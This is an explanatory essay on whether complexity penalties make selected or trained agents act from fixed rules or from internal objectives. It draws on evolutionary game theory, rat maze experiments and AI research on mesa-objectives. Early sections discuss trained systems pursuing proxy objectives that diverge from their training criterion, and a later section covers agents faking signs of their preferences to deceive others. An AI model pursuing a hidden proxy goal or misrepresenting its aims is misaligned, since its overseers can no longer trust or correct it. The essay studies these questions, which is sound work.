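# Do complexity penalties favour fixed behaviour or an internal objective? What evolutionary models of preferences suggest about trained AI

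## Acting from a rule and acting from a goal

Natural selection and neural network training both keep the variants that score well, and the score depends only on what an agent does. Two agents that work quite differently inside can therefore score the same. For example, one animal may find food because it always turns right at a fork, while another finds it because it knows where the food is and heads there. As long as the food stays put, the two eat equally well and leave equally many offspring. But brains use energy, and once complexity lowers the score, the two animals no longer score the same. Does selection then leave an agent with a set response or with a goal of its own?

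Whether an agent acts from a rule or from a goal matters mostly when circumstances change. If an agent follows a fixed rule that no longer fits, it does badly. An agent with a goal can find new ways to achieve it, but if that goal differs from what selection rewarded, the agent will use this ability to pursue something else. Economists came to the question while trying to explain altruism and spite, and AI researchers while worrying about what trained systems might pursue outside training, so the two groups use different words for much the same things.

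The *selection criterion* determines which agents survive or which parameters a training run keeps. It is fitness in evolution, and in training it is either reward, a score that training raises, or loss, an error score that training lowers. A *policy* is the mapping from what an agent observes to what it does, which game theorists call a strategy. Some policies are *fixed action rules*, which play a set action in a given context whatever the other agent is like. Others are *utility-maximising*, meaning that the agent works out which action yields the most of some quantity, called its *subjective utility*, and takes that action. Subjective utility may differ from the agent's fitness.

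For trained systems, the matching term is *internal objective*, a criterion that the system represents internally and uses to choose among options. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this a mesa-objective and stresses that good performance doesn't prove a system has one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it doesn't search through options or rank them, as its designer did. An internal objective that differs from the selection criterion but scored well under it during selection is a *proxy objective*.

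### Fitness and reward, genomes and parameters

Applying results about evolution to AI training requires treating fitness as reward (or as loss with the sign reversed) and the genome as the network's parameters. The parameters are the numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved the correspondence for one simple case. They took a single network and mutated it by adding a small random number, drawn from a bell curve of variance σ², to every parameter. A mutation that does not raise the loss always survives, and one that raises it by ΔU survives with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the selection is. As the mutations become small, the parameters move as they would under gradient descent, the standard training method of repeatedly stepping in the direction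 that lowers the loss fastest, even though mutation and selection never compute that direction. The learning rate is βσ²/2, and the movement also includes random noise that averages out over many runs.

The proof covers one network at a time. Whitelam and colleagues say that more elaborate schemes, such as mutating populations of communicating networks or altering a network's wiring, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Their loss is also a fixed function of the parameters, whereas in a game an agent's fitness depends on who else is in the population. The closest parallel to evolution in games is therefore a set of agents that train together. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022) have this case in mind in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* when they suggest that their evolutionary model might predict something about reinforcement learning (training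 by reward). Evolution also differs from training in that a genome builds a brain that keeps learning for years, while a network's parameters are usually the finished product. Hubinger and colleagues, who use human evolution as their main illustration, say in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

### Changing the world so that the two come apart

If a rule and a goal produce the same behaviour, watching more of that behaviour will not tell us which one is behind it. We have to change the world so that the two predict different actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to formally define an agent as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were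 wider.

Their smallest example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left wins it with probability 0.30. A mouse that always goes right and a mouse that wants cheese behave identically here. If the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, and the mouse learns this, the cheese-seeking mouse goes left, while the right-going mouse still goes right and misses the cheese 70 per cent of the time. The two would also behave differently if the ice usually made the mouse slide the wrong way, since that too changes what a choice leads to.

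The test works only if the mouse can find out about the change. If an agent could not have known about a change, its failure to adapt is not evidence either way. This complicates the test for any system that has stopped learning. A thermostat does not adapt when someone rewires the heater so that it cools, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, but the thermostat alone is not. They say the same of most policies produced by reinforcement learning, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the frozen policy generally will not change. An experimenter looking for a goal in a frozen network therefore has to make the change observable to the network.

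### Rats in a cross-shaped maze

Psychologists ran this kind of test decades before anyone formalised it. In the 1940s, Clark Hull's school held that an animal in a maze learns links between stimuli and movements, while Edward Tolman's held that it learns the layout and what to expect where. In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish tested the two views in a cross-shaped maze, starting rats sometimes from the north arm and sometimes from the south. For one group, the food was always in the same arm, so the correct turn depended on the start (*place learning*). For the other group, the food moved between the east and west arms so that the same turn always led to it (*response learning*). *An Application of Geometric Principles to the Place-Versus-Response Issue* (Williams, 1974) reports that every rat in the place group met the learning criterion within eight trials, while only three rats in the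 response group met it at all. Tolman's team concluded that heading for a place comes more naturally to a rat than repeating a turn.

Speed of learning shows which task is easier, but not what guides a rat when either method would work. Blodgett and McCutchan soon built a version of the task that both methods solve, and later laboratories refined it into the form that *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes. The rat always starts from the north arm and finds food in the west arm, to its right. After some days, the experimenter starts it from the south arm. A rat that has learned to turn right now runs east, while one that has learned where the food is turns left and runs west.

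Blodgett and McCutchan's rats mostly kept making the same turn, contrary to what Tolman's result would suggest, and a decade of mixed findings followed. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle argued that rats use whatever cues are relevant and are not by nature either place learners or response learners. The experiments support this fairly well. Rats tend to learn a place when the room is full of distinctive objects and a turn when the surroundings are bare.

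The amount of training also matters. In *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, Packard and McGaugh (1996) gave rats four trials a day for fourteen days and tested them from the opposite arm on days 8 and 16. Control rats, which received only salt water, went to the place on day 8 and repeated the turn on day 16. Other rats received lidocaine, which temporarily silences brain tissue, just before each test. When the lidocaine silenced the caudate nucleus, a region that supports habits, the rats went to the place on both days. So the long-trained rats still knew where the food was, but a habit had taken over. When it silenced the hippocampus, a region that supports spatial memory, the rats showed no preference on day 8 and repeated the turn on day 16. Earlier experimenters had reported the shift from place to turn in 1950 and 1964, as Packard recounts in *Place Versus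 Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*. The shift is not universal. Goodman lists water mazes in which rats begin with no preference or with the turn, and experiments in which stress pushes them towards the turn.

Geerts, Chersi and colleagues (2020), in *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, used a computer model with two systems to reproduce the shift from pursuing a goal to acting from habit with practice. One system predicts which locations the animal will visit and combines these predictions with what it has learned about rewards there. The other looks up a stored value for each movement. The model weights each system by how reliable its recent predictions have been, with a bias towards the lookup system because it needs less computation. The lookup system takes over once practice has made it reliable. This bias resembles a complexity penalty,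 but it acts within a single lifetime, so the model doesn't show how selection would affect a lineage.

The place-going rat may not be goal-directed, because it may merely have learned a different rule, "run towards the window". Starting the rat from the opposite arm separates a turn from a location, but it does not show that the rat goes to the location *for the food*. Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018), in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze*, tested this by making the rats want the food less. Before one test they let each rat eat its fill of the chocolate pellets it had been working for, and before the other they gave it ordinary chow. Neither arm held food during the tests, so the rats could not learn from finding the pellets disappointing there. Of the 24 rats, 14 went to the place after chow and 6 did after chocolate. In each test, the rest repeated the turn.

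Kosaki and colleagues infer that the place strategy depends on what the rat expects the food to be worth and that the turning habit does not. The rats did not run measurably slower, as they should have if they were just avoiding food they had tired of. A second experiment, in a room with more conspicuous landmarks, gave a slightly different result. Rats with intact brains still went to the place after eating their fill but took longer to get there, while rats with hippocampal damage kept making the same turn at about the same speed. These results also fit a goal-directed place strategy and a habitual turn, but the evidence for a reversal in choices comes only from the 24 rats of the first experiment.

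### Having an objective, and having the right one

A rat that runs west for chocolate has a goal other than producing offspring. Whether an agent has an internal objective is a separate question from whether that objective differs from the selection criterion. Hubinger and colleagues make the same distinction. Most organisms, such as plants, carry out responses that evolution has fixed in advance and are not trying to achieve anything. Humans do pursue objectives, but few care how common their genes are in the population, and some decide to have no children.

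Acting from a rule and acting from a goal are easy to confuse in an experiment. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door and trained in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may head for the red objects. An agent with the proxy objective "reach something red" would do this, and so would an agent with no objective, only a reflex to approach red. The new maze shows that the agent's behaviour no longer matches the selection criterion. Finding out whether the agent has an objective takes a further change, such as blocking the direct path to the red object and seeing whether the agent plans a way round.

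Even then, the inference is incomplete. Hubinger and colleagues explicitly define an optimiser by its internal structure rather than its behaviour, while Kenton and colleagues define an agent by how its behaviour would change. A long enough list of fixed rules, one for each situation an experimenter thinks of, would pass every behavioural test without containing any objective. The list grows with each new situation, which is one reason complexity penalties are relevant to the question.

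### What it takes for a strategy to last

When an agent's fitness depends on what others do, no strategy is good or bad by itself, so we have to ask what would happen to a population in which everyone used it. In game theory, a *payoff* is the number a player receives from the combination of actions played. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they collide. A *best response* is the action with the highest payoff given what the other player does, so the best response to a driver who keeps left is to keep left.

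Write f(x, y) for the fitness of an agent with strategy x when it meets one with strategy y. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the standard definitions for a population in which everyone plays x:

- x is a *Nash equilibrium* if no other strategy y does better against it, that is, f(x, x) ≥ f(y, x). Everyone keeping left is one, and so is everyone keeping right.
- x is *neutrally stable* if, in addition, whenever a mutant y ties with it, so that f(y, x) = f(x, x), x does at least as well against the mutant as the mutant does against itself: f(x, y) ≥ f(y, y). Keeping left is neutrally stable even if some drivers watch the oncoming car and match its side, keeping left when they meet each other, because these watchers do exactly as well as everyone else.
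- x is *evolutionarily stable* if that last inequality is always strict, f(x, y) > f(y, y). If keeping left and keeping right are the only strategies, keeping left passes, since a lone right-hand driver crashes into everybody and no mutant ties.

Neutral stability is a stricter condition than Nash equilibrium. For example, free telephones might be worth 1 to each of two people if both have one, and nothing otherwise. A population without telephones is then in Nash equilibrium, because a lone owner gains nothing, but it is not neutrally stable, because two owners who meet do better than their neighbours. Selection drives rare mutants out of a population whose strategy is evolutionarily stable, but if the strategy is only neutrally stable, selection may not act against a mutant that ties in every encounter, so the watchers could spread by chance.

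A complexity penalty removes such ties. Fitness becomes the payoff minus a penalty c(x) that depends on the strategy x and applies however the encounter turns out, just as an animal's brain uses energy whether or not a hunt succeeds. Suppose the penalty for watching the other car is 0.01. A watcher among drivers who always keep left then nets 0.99 while they net 1, so keeping left is evolutionarily stable again. In a population of watchers, a driver who always keeps left nets 1 against their 0.99 and spreads. The penalty doesn't change the payoffs, and any positive penalty is enough, however small, because nothing else separates the two strategies.

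Much then depends on whether the penalty applies to computation or to memory. Watching the other driver takes computation at every meeting. Keeping to a memorised side of the road takes almost none, but a driver who crosses many borders has to remember the side for each country.

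## How selection can favour a utility that differs from fitness

Suppose every agent in a population chooses whatever gives it the most subjective utility. If an agent's fitness depends only on its own choices and it sees its situation accurately, selection should leave only agents whose subjective utility is their fitness, because an agent that aims at anything else will sometimes give up offspring to get it. But selection can favour a different utility when fitness also depends on what others do and others can tell what an agent wants.

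Economists study such cases with the *indirect evolutionary approach*, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. Agents in these models inherit a utility function, whereas in ordinary evolutionary game theory they inherit an action, such as keeping left. They use the utility function to choose actions in a *base game*, whose payoffs determine their fitness and therefore which utility functions become more common. Economists usually assume that agents adjust their behaviour much faster than the mix of preferences changes, so that by the time selection acts, they are playing a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the payoffs are their own utilities.

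The early work was about reciprocity and trust. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, asked why it might be rational to retaliate when the damage is already done. He answered that agents with an incentive to retaliate reproduce more successfully. If others know that an agent will retaliate even at a loss, they have a reason to leave it alone. According to *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018), Güth and Kliemt named the approach in 1998 and showed that trustworthiness can be evolutionarily stable if others can observe it.

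All of this work takes for granted that agents have an objective, and asks only whether it will match the selection criterion.

### A game in which each player's effort affects the other

Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, asked whether altruism can survive among agents who know each other's preferences. In the game they studied, two players each choose an effort a, and player i's payoff is

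u_i = a_i(κa_j + m − a_i).

Each unit of i's effort returns m, plus κ times the other player's effort, minus i's own effort a_i, so each unit returns less as i puts in more. If κ is positive, each player's effort makes the other's more productive, as when two people hunt large game together. If κ is negative, each player's effort makes the other's less productive, as when two people gather food from the same poor patch. The results below hold for nonzero κ from −2 up to 1.

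Each player maximises a subjective utility made of its own payoff plus α times the other's:

V_i = u_i + α_i u_j.

The preference weight α is positive for an altruist, negative for a spiteful player and zero for an egoist. Fitness is u_i alone, whatever the player's α.

To find what the players do, consider a small increase in a_i. It changes i's own payoff at the rate κa_j + m − 2a_i and the other's payoff at the rate κa_j, which i counts with weight α_i. Player i stops where these add up to zero, so its best response is

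a_i = [m + κ(1 + α_i)a_j] / 2.

If both players have the same α, they choose the same equilibrium action, a = m/(2 − κ(1 + α)). From here on m is 1, so this action is 1/(2 − κ(1 + α)).

Which α is stable? Take a mutant in a population whose members all have weight α. By the formula above, if the mutant raises its effort by one unit, its partner's best response moves by r = κ(1 + α)/2. The mutant's fitness therefore changes at the rate κa_j + m − 2a_i through its own action, plus rκa_i through its partner's reply. Fitness is highest where this sum is zero. The mutant itself stops where κa_j + m − 2a_i + α_iκa_j is zero. The two conditions agree when α_i a_j = r a_i. In a stable population the best mutant is no different from everyone else, so the actions are equal and α = r. In other words, the stable weight on the other player's payoff is exactly the amount by which the other player responds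 to a unit of effort. Solving α = κ(1 + α)/2 gives

α* = κ/(2 − κ).

Bester and Güth allowed only weights between 0 and 1, so for negative κ they found that egoism was stable. Bolle and Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, dropped the restriction and found spite. (Alger and Weibull's survey gives the stable α as κ/2, but this is a slip: the equivalent weight they derive just before it converts to κ/(2 − κ).)

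The table compares populations in which everyone has the same weight.

| κ | Population | α | Action | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Egoists | 0 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| 0.5 | Stable altruists | 0.333 | 0.750 | 0.469 |
| 0.5 | Full altruists | 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| −0.5 | Egoists | 0 | 0.400 | 0.160 |
| −0.5 | Stable spiteful players | −0.2 | 0.417 | 0.156 |
| −0.5 | Full altruists | 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

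Selection makes everyone better off than in a population of egoists when effort helps the other player, and worse off when effort hurts the other player. A population of full altruists would be fitter in both cases, but it is not stable because less altruistic mutants can take advantage of it. With κ = 0.5, a mutant with α = 1/3 among full altruists has a fitness of 0.52, while the altruists have 0.50.

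### Preference as commitment

The first altruist in a population of egoists shows why altruism can raise fitness. With κ = 0.5 and α = 1/3 for the altruist, it exerts effort 0.727, more than would maximize its own fitness given its partner's effort. Its egoistic partner knows this and raises its own effort from 0.667 to 0.682, because working with a harder worker makes its own work more productive. The altruist's fitness is then 0.4463, compared with 0.4444 for egoists who meet each other. If the partner had stayed at 0.667, the altruist's fitness would have been only 0.4408. The partner's fitness is even higher, at 0.465, but this barely raises the average fitness of egoists, since nearly all of them meet other egoists.

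Spite works the same way with the signs reversed. When κ is −0.5, a player with α = −0.2 among egoists raises its effort to 0.421. Its partner lowers its own effort to 0.395, and the spiteful player earns 0.1607 instead of 0.16. Once everyone is spiteful, nobody reduces their effort enough to offset the extra effort, and fitness falls to 0.1563. An individual does not gain by returning to egoism, because a lone egoist among spiteful players earns 0.1558.

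An egoist could not get the same effect by promising to work harder, because its partner would know that the egoist would prefer to break the promise when the time came. The altruist prefers the higher effort, so its partner can rely on it. Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that such commitments can be worth having even when they look self-defeating. An agent that always put in a fixed amount of effort would also be committed, without needing a utility.

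Firms can make a similar commitment through their managers' contracts. Alger and Weibull's survey describes a 1987 model by Fershtman and Judd in which two firms sell the same product and each owner chooses what to reward their manager for. Suppose the price is 25 minus total output and each unit costs 10 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 5 units and earns 25. If one owner instead gives profit a weight of 0.7 and sales revenue a weight of 0.3, that manager produces 7 units and the rival cuts back to 4. The first firm earns 28 and the rival 16. But the rival's owner can do the same. When both use this contract, each firm makes 6 units and earns 18, and neither owner can gain by changing their contract alone. So competition need not favour managers who aim at profit, even if only profitable firms survive.

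The first altruist has a small advantage, about 0.4 per cent of fitness. If choosing a best response reduced the altruist's fitness by even 0.002 more than choosing reduces the egoists' fitness, the advantage would disappear.

### Almost any distortion can pay

The externality game is one example of a general result. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved that in almost every game with smoothly varying actions, and for almost every way of distorting a player's utility, some amount of the distortion raises fitness. "Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning roughly that a game and a distortion picked at random would have zero probability of being an exception.

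The argument needs only one derivative. Let τ be the size of the distortion, with τ = 0 for an agent whose utility is its fitness. A small change in τ alters the agent's fitness at the rate

(∂u_i/∂a_i)(da_i/dτ) + (∂u_i/∂a_j)(da_j/dτ).

The first term is the effect of the agent's own change in behaviour. At τ = 0 it is zero, because the agent is already doing what is best for its fitness, so a small change in its behaviour barely affects its fitness. The second term is the effect of the other player's response, and there is usually no reason for it to be zero. A small distortion in one direction or the other will therefore usually increase the agent's fitness. Heifetz and colleagues conclude that a population will not settle on pure fitness maximisation under any process in which fitter types spread at the expense of less fit ones. The argument assumes that players respond to each other's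 actual preferences, and it doesn't determine how large the distortion will be.

A companion paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007), gives the direction in which selection distorts preferences in games that have a single equilibrium for each pair of types and satisfy some further conditions. The direction depends on whether more effort by one player helps or harms the other, whether it makes the other want to do more or less, and whether the distortion makes an agent do more or less. For altruism, the first and third factors always go together, since an altruist does more when its effort helps and less when it harms, so the direction depends only on the second. Altruism evolves when more effort by one player makes the other want to do more (*strategic complements*), and spite evolves when it makes the other want to do less (*strategic substitutes*).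 Alger and Weibull suggest that populations that lived by hunting big game might therefore have evolved more altruism than those that lived by gathering, though they offer this as an illustration and do not test it.

The companion paper also models players who care only about themselves but misjudge m, the return on their own effort. In the externality game, selection makes them overconfident whatever the sign of κ. They act as if m were about 1.09 when κ is 0.5, and about 1.05 when κ is −0.5. With κ = 0.5, the same game can therefore produce altruists or overconfident egoists, depending on which mutations occur. Selection favours a utility for its effect on the partner's behaviour, and different utilities can have the same effect. This makes it hard to predict an evolved objective from the selection criterion alone.

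The theorem does not cover games with only a few possible actions, where a slight change in utility may not alter the choice, though a larger change can. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) studied two-player games in which each player cooperates or defects, and gives a weight δ to the other's payoff and 1 − δ to its own. For example, in one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and mutual defection gives each 2, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player with δ = 0.3 values mutual cooperation at 4 and exploiting a cooperator at 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so it cooperates with a cooperator. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and defecting at 2, so it defects.

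A single fixed weight thus produces tit-for-tat behaviour that nobody wrote into the agent. In Salahshour and Couzin's simulations, a lone defector got 5, and cooperation evolved once the payoff for mutual cooperation exceeded 4. For egoists, defection is the only equilibrium when that payoff is below 5. Two players with δ = 0.3 could also get stuck in mutual defection, since each would be responding correctly to the other. Salahshour and Couzin say that their result depends crucially on individuals being able to recognise each other's altruism.

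### When others cannot see the preference

If players cannot see each other's preferences, the benefit of commitment disappears. The partner of a lone altruist with κ = 0.5 cannot tell it from an egoist and plays 0.667 as usual. The altruist maximises its own utility by playing 0.722, which gives it a fitness of 0.441, less than the 0.444 that egoists get. Egoists can also invade an established population of altruists. The altruists play 0.75 and get 0.469, but an undetected egoist among them plays 0.688 and gets 0.473.

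Ok and Vega-Redondo, and separately Ely and Yilankaya, showed in 2001 that this holds in general. When preferences are completely hidden, selection favours payoff maximisation and the population returns to an equilibrium of the base game. Possajennikov likewise found that only selfish preferences are stable in the quadratic game under incomplete information. Alger and Weibull point out in their survey that the general result also requires a very large population whose members meet at random.

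Even then, selection fixes only behaviour. An agent that likes the number 0.667 and has no interest in payoffs does as well in the externality game as an egoist. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) calls such types "behavioral alikes" and leaves them out of its stability results for this reason. So hiding preferences guarantees only that what agents want leads them to the right action in the games they have been playing, not that they want fitness.

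The stable weight falls if players see each other's weight in only some of their meetings and otherwise know only what is usual in the population. Repeating the calculation for κ = 0.5 gives a stable weight of about 0.15 when they see it half the time and about 0.03 when they see it one time in ten, compared with 0.33 when they always see it. Noise in what players see may matter less. In an example with overconfident players, Heifetz and colleagues added a random error of limited size to each player's observation, and the population still converged to the same overconfidence as with perfect observation. They could not prove this for games in general, because games with noisy observation usually have too many equilibria.

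DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that one agent can see another's utility function. They point to results from the 1990s on repeated play, where under certain conditions players who keep updating their beliefs come to predict each other accurately. A much simpler process can also work. Heifetz and colleagues note that in games like this one, players who merely respond to each other's last action reach the same equilibrium as players who know each other's preferences. For example, the hidden altruist starts at 0.722, the egoist responds with 0.681, the altruist moves to 0.727, and after one more exchange they are practically where they would have been with full knowledge. The egoist doesn't need to know why the altruist works hard, as long as it has time to react before the payoffs that matter come in.

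But if agents judge each other by signs, they can gain by faking those signs. In the population of altruists, an egoist that passes for an altruist gets the same 0.473 as the hidden egoist above. Heller and Mohlin (2019) modelled this by letting preferences evolve together with the ability to deceive others about them. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, what is stable in this model depends on whether the cognitive burden of this ability is high enough relative to the gains from deception. Heifetz and colleagues likewise found that distorted preferences survive when agents can misrepresent themselves but incur a penalty that rises ever faster with the size of the lie. Visible preferences are therefore a reasonable assumption where lying is heavily penalised or where partners watch each other for a long time, but a poor one for brief meetings between strangers.

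### Meeting one's own kind

Concern for others can also evolve when preferences are completely hidden, if agents with the same preferences meet more often than they would by chance. This can happen because relatives often live near each other, or because people tend to learn their values from the people they deal with. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull measure this tendency to meet one's own type with an *index of assortativity* σ, which is the probability that a very rare mutant meets another of its type. It is 0 if meetings are random and 1/2 between siblings.

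They proved that, under mild conditions, selection then favours agents with the utility

(1 − σ)·u(x, y) + σ·u(x, x),

where x is the agent's own action and y its partner's. The first part is ordinary self-interest. The second is what the agent would get if its partner did the same as it does, which resembles Immanuel Kant's rule to act only as one could want everyone to act. Alger and Weibull call an agent that mixes the two in any proportion *homo moralis*, and the stable type is the one whose weight on the moral part equals σ. Any type that settles on a single different action is open to invasion. If σ is 0, the formula reduces to plain egoism, in agreement with the 2001 results.

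In the externality game, maximising this utility leads to the action 1/(2 − κ(1 + σ)). For siblings, the action is 0.8 and fitness is 0.48 when κ = 0.5. When κ = −0.5, siblings choose 0.364 and get a fitness of 0.165, higher than the 0.160 that egoists get. In this second case, hidden preferences with assortative matching lead to restraint rather than the spite that visible preferences lead to.

The two mechanisms also differ in how far the agent's utility departs from what selection rewards. The visible altruist wants something that selection does not reward, and benefits only because of how others react. Homo moralis with weight σ maximises exactly the average fitness of a rare mutant, given that such mutants sometimes meet each other. Its utility therefore matches what selection rewards, even though it differs from the agent's own payoff in a given encounter.

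Researchers disagree about whether this makes agents moral or merely altruistic. We cannot tell from the externality game, because an ordinary altruist with α = σ plays the same action. In *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) looked for a game in which the two behave differently and homo moralis wins, and proved that there is none if mixed or asymmetric strategies are allowed. They first noticed that Alger and Weibull call a type stable if it beats mutants in every equilibrium, so a type passes automatically if there is no equilibrium. When they closed this loophole by letting players randomise, the outcome depended on how they extended the moral utility to random choices. With one extension, the two types behaved differently and altruists could invade. With the other, homo moralis could not be invaded, but everything it did in equilibrium was also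 an equilibrium for altruists. Their objection is only to the claim that assortative matching favours Kantian reasoning over ordinary altruism, not to the importance of assortative matching itself.

Visible preferences and assortative matching can also act together. For siblings who can see each other's weights, the first-order condition in Alger and Weibull's survey gives a stable α of about 0.77 when κ is 0.5 and about 0.23 when κ is −0.5. Commitment moves the weight above or below one half, but between siblings it no longer produces spite. *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions* (Alger and Lehmann, 2023) also lets agents adjust their preferences to the type they recognise in their partner. The agents became pure Kantians towards their own type, and towards other types they used the weight that would have been stable without assortment.

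### Choosing whom to deal with

In all these models, chance or family decides who meets whom. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, instead let two agents leave their partners for each other if both prefer to and they can agree on how to play. Neither pure selfishness nor concern only for the joint payoff is then sure to do well in every game. Selfish agents can get stuck in an inefficient equilibrium, and agents who care only about the joint payoff may accept a very small share of it.

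Two kinds of preference avoid both problems when everyone's type is visible. *Morally constrained selfish* agents maximise the joint payoff and, among the options that do so, choose the one that gives them the most. *Parochial efficient* agents get utility only from interacting with their own type, and in those interactions they maximise the joint payoff.

When types are hidden, the morally constrained agents can lose their advantage. One of them may hesitate to leave a bad match because the next partner might exploit it. A parochial agent gets nothing from other types anyway, so it loses nothing by trying a new partner. Wang and Wu prove that parochial efficient agents earn on average at least as much as any competing type, however common or rare they are. Hidden preferences therefore need not return a population to the selfish equilibrium if its members can choose their partners. However,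 the proof describes matches that nobody wants to leave and does not show that a population would reach them. It also assumes that agents can change partners without any loss and that their utility depends directly on a partner's type, even when they cannot observe it.

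## Why a fixed action wins in a single game

Altruism and spite spread in the externality game because partners respond to them. An agent that always plays the same action does not respond, and the indirect evolutionary approach leaves such agents out. DiGiovanni and colleagues include them in a model where they compete with utility maximisers, which each have a preference weight α. A utility maximiser plays its best response to a fixed action, and two utility maximisers play the equilibrium under their own utilities, as before. Each player sees its partner's fixed action or preference weight before the game starts.

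Ignoring a partner can benefit an agent because responding leaves it open to exploitation. When κ is −0.5, an egoist who meets a spiteful player with α = −0.2 cuts its effort in response, and the egoist's fitness falls from 0.16 to 0.156. If the partner always plays 0.4 instead, the spiteful player can't make it cut its effort. The spiteful player responds with 0.42 and gets only 0.1596, less than it would have got as an egoist.

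### Two populations that are only neutrally stable

DiGiovanni and colleagues first assume that optimising carries no complexity penalty. Their Proposition 1 covers symmetric two-player games with unique best responses and equilibria in which, for any action, some preference weight would lead a player to choose it. In these games, a fixed action rule is a Nash equilibrium only if it plays the base game's equilibrium action, and a utility-maximising strategy is one only if no other preference weight does better against it. The fixed rule that plays the equilibrium action is neutrally stable, as is any preference weight that was neutrally stable before fixed rules entered the competition, but no strategy is evolutionarily stable.

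With κ = 0.5, two strategies pass. One always plays 0.667, and the other, the altruists' strategy, maximises utility with α = 1/3. Altruists respond to a fixed action x with 0.5 + x/3, so a rule that always plays x earns x(1.25 − 5x/6) against them. This is highest at x = 0.75, which is what altruists already play with each other. A rule that plays 0.7 or 0.8 earns 0.467, while the altruists earn 0.469. The same holds in general, because some preference weight would lead to any action a rule might play, and the altruists already do at least as well as every other weight. But a rule that always plays 0.75 ties with the altruists in every meeting, so they are only neutrally stable.

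When everyone in a population always plays 0.667, no mutant can earn more by playing something else, because 0.667 is the equilibrium of the base game. If the population plays any other fixed action, a mutant that plays the best response to it earns more. But egoists who work out their best response to 0.667 also play 0.667, so they earn the same as players who follow the fixed rule and can spread by chance.

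A population of these egoists behaves exactly like the fixed-rule population, but it would not be stable. An altruist can invade it because egoists respond to the altruist's presence, but among agents that always play 0.667, an altruist earns only 0.441, less than their 0.444. So the fixed rule protects a population from mutants that would profit by influencing it.

With both kinds of strategy in the model, altruism can persist, but the model no longer predicts it.

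### What a cost of optimising changes

In a single game, a fixed rule needs less computation than a strategy that works out a best response to each partner. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for optimising, ε_R, from the fitness of every utility maximiser but not from that of a fixed action rule. They prove in Proposition 2 that, for any ε_R above zero, the rule that always plays the base game's equilibrium action is the only Nash equilibrium and is evolutionarily stable. The proof requires only unique equilibria and best responses.

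1. Take any population of utility maximisers with the same preference weight. A mutant that always plays the action they play with each other gets the same response from them and the same payoff, but does not pay ε_R. It therefore does better than they do, whatever their preference weight.
2. Among fixed rules, only the one that plays the base game's equilibrium action is a best response to itself. Mutants with a better action can invade all the others.
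3. Against that rule, any other fixed action earns strictly less. A utility maximiser earns at most the equilibrium payoff minus ε_R, which is also less. No mutant even ties.

The first step applies to egoists as well as altruists. Egoists have exactly the utility that selection rewards, but they still lose to a rule that produces the same behaviour with a smaller complexity penalty. In this model, then, the penalty determines whether agents have an objective at all, whether or not that objective matches fitness.

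With κ = 0.5, the first rule to invade the altruists always plays 0.75. It earns 0.469 whether it meets an altruist or a copy of itself, while the altruists earn 0.469 − ε_R, so its advantage is the same however common it is. If ε_R is 0.001 and agents leave offspring in proportion to their fitness, the rule grows from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in about 4,300 generations. If ε_R is 0.00001, as in DiGiovanni and colleagues' simulations, this would take about 430,000 generations.

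The copies behave like altruists only as long as nobody takes advantage of them. If a mutant always plays 0.6875, altruists cut their own effort to 0.729, and the mutant earns 0.465 against them. The copies keep playing 0.75, so the mutant earns 0.473 against them. The mutant does better than the copies once the copies make up more than about 45 per cent of the population, and mutants that cut their effort by less can do so at a lower share. When the altruists have gone, the fixed action falls step by step. The table shows the best mutant at each stage, but smaller steps lead to the same final action.

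| Action everyone plays | Fitness | Best action for a mutant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 0.469 | 0.688 |
| 0.688 | 0.451 | 0.672 |
| 0.672 | 0.446 | 0.668 |
| 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.667 |

The population ends up about 5 per cent less fit than the altruists were, even if the penalty that started the process was a thousand times smaller than this loss. When κ is −0.5, the same process raises everyone's fitness. One rule plays the spiteful players' action of 0.417, other rules then replace it, and the population settles at 0.4, with a fitness of 0.160 instead of 0.156.

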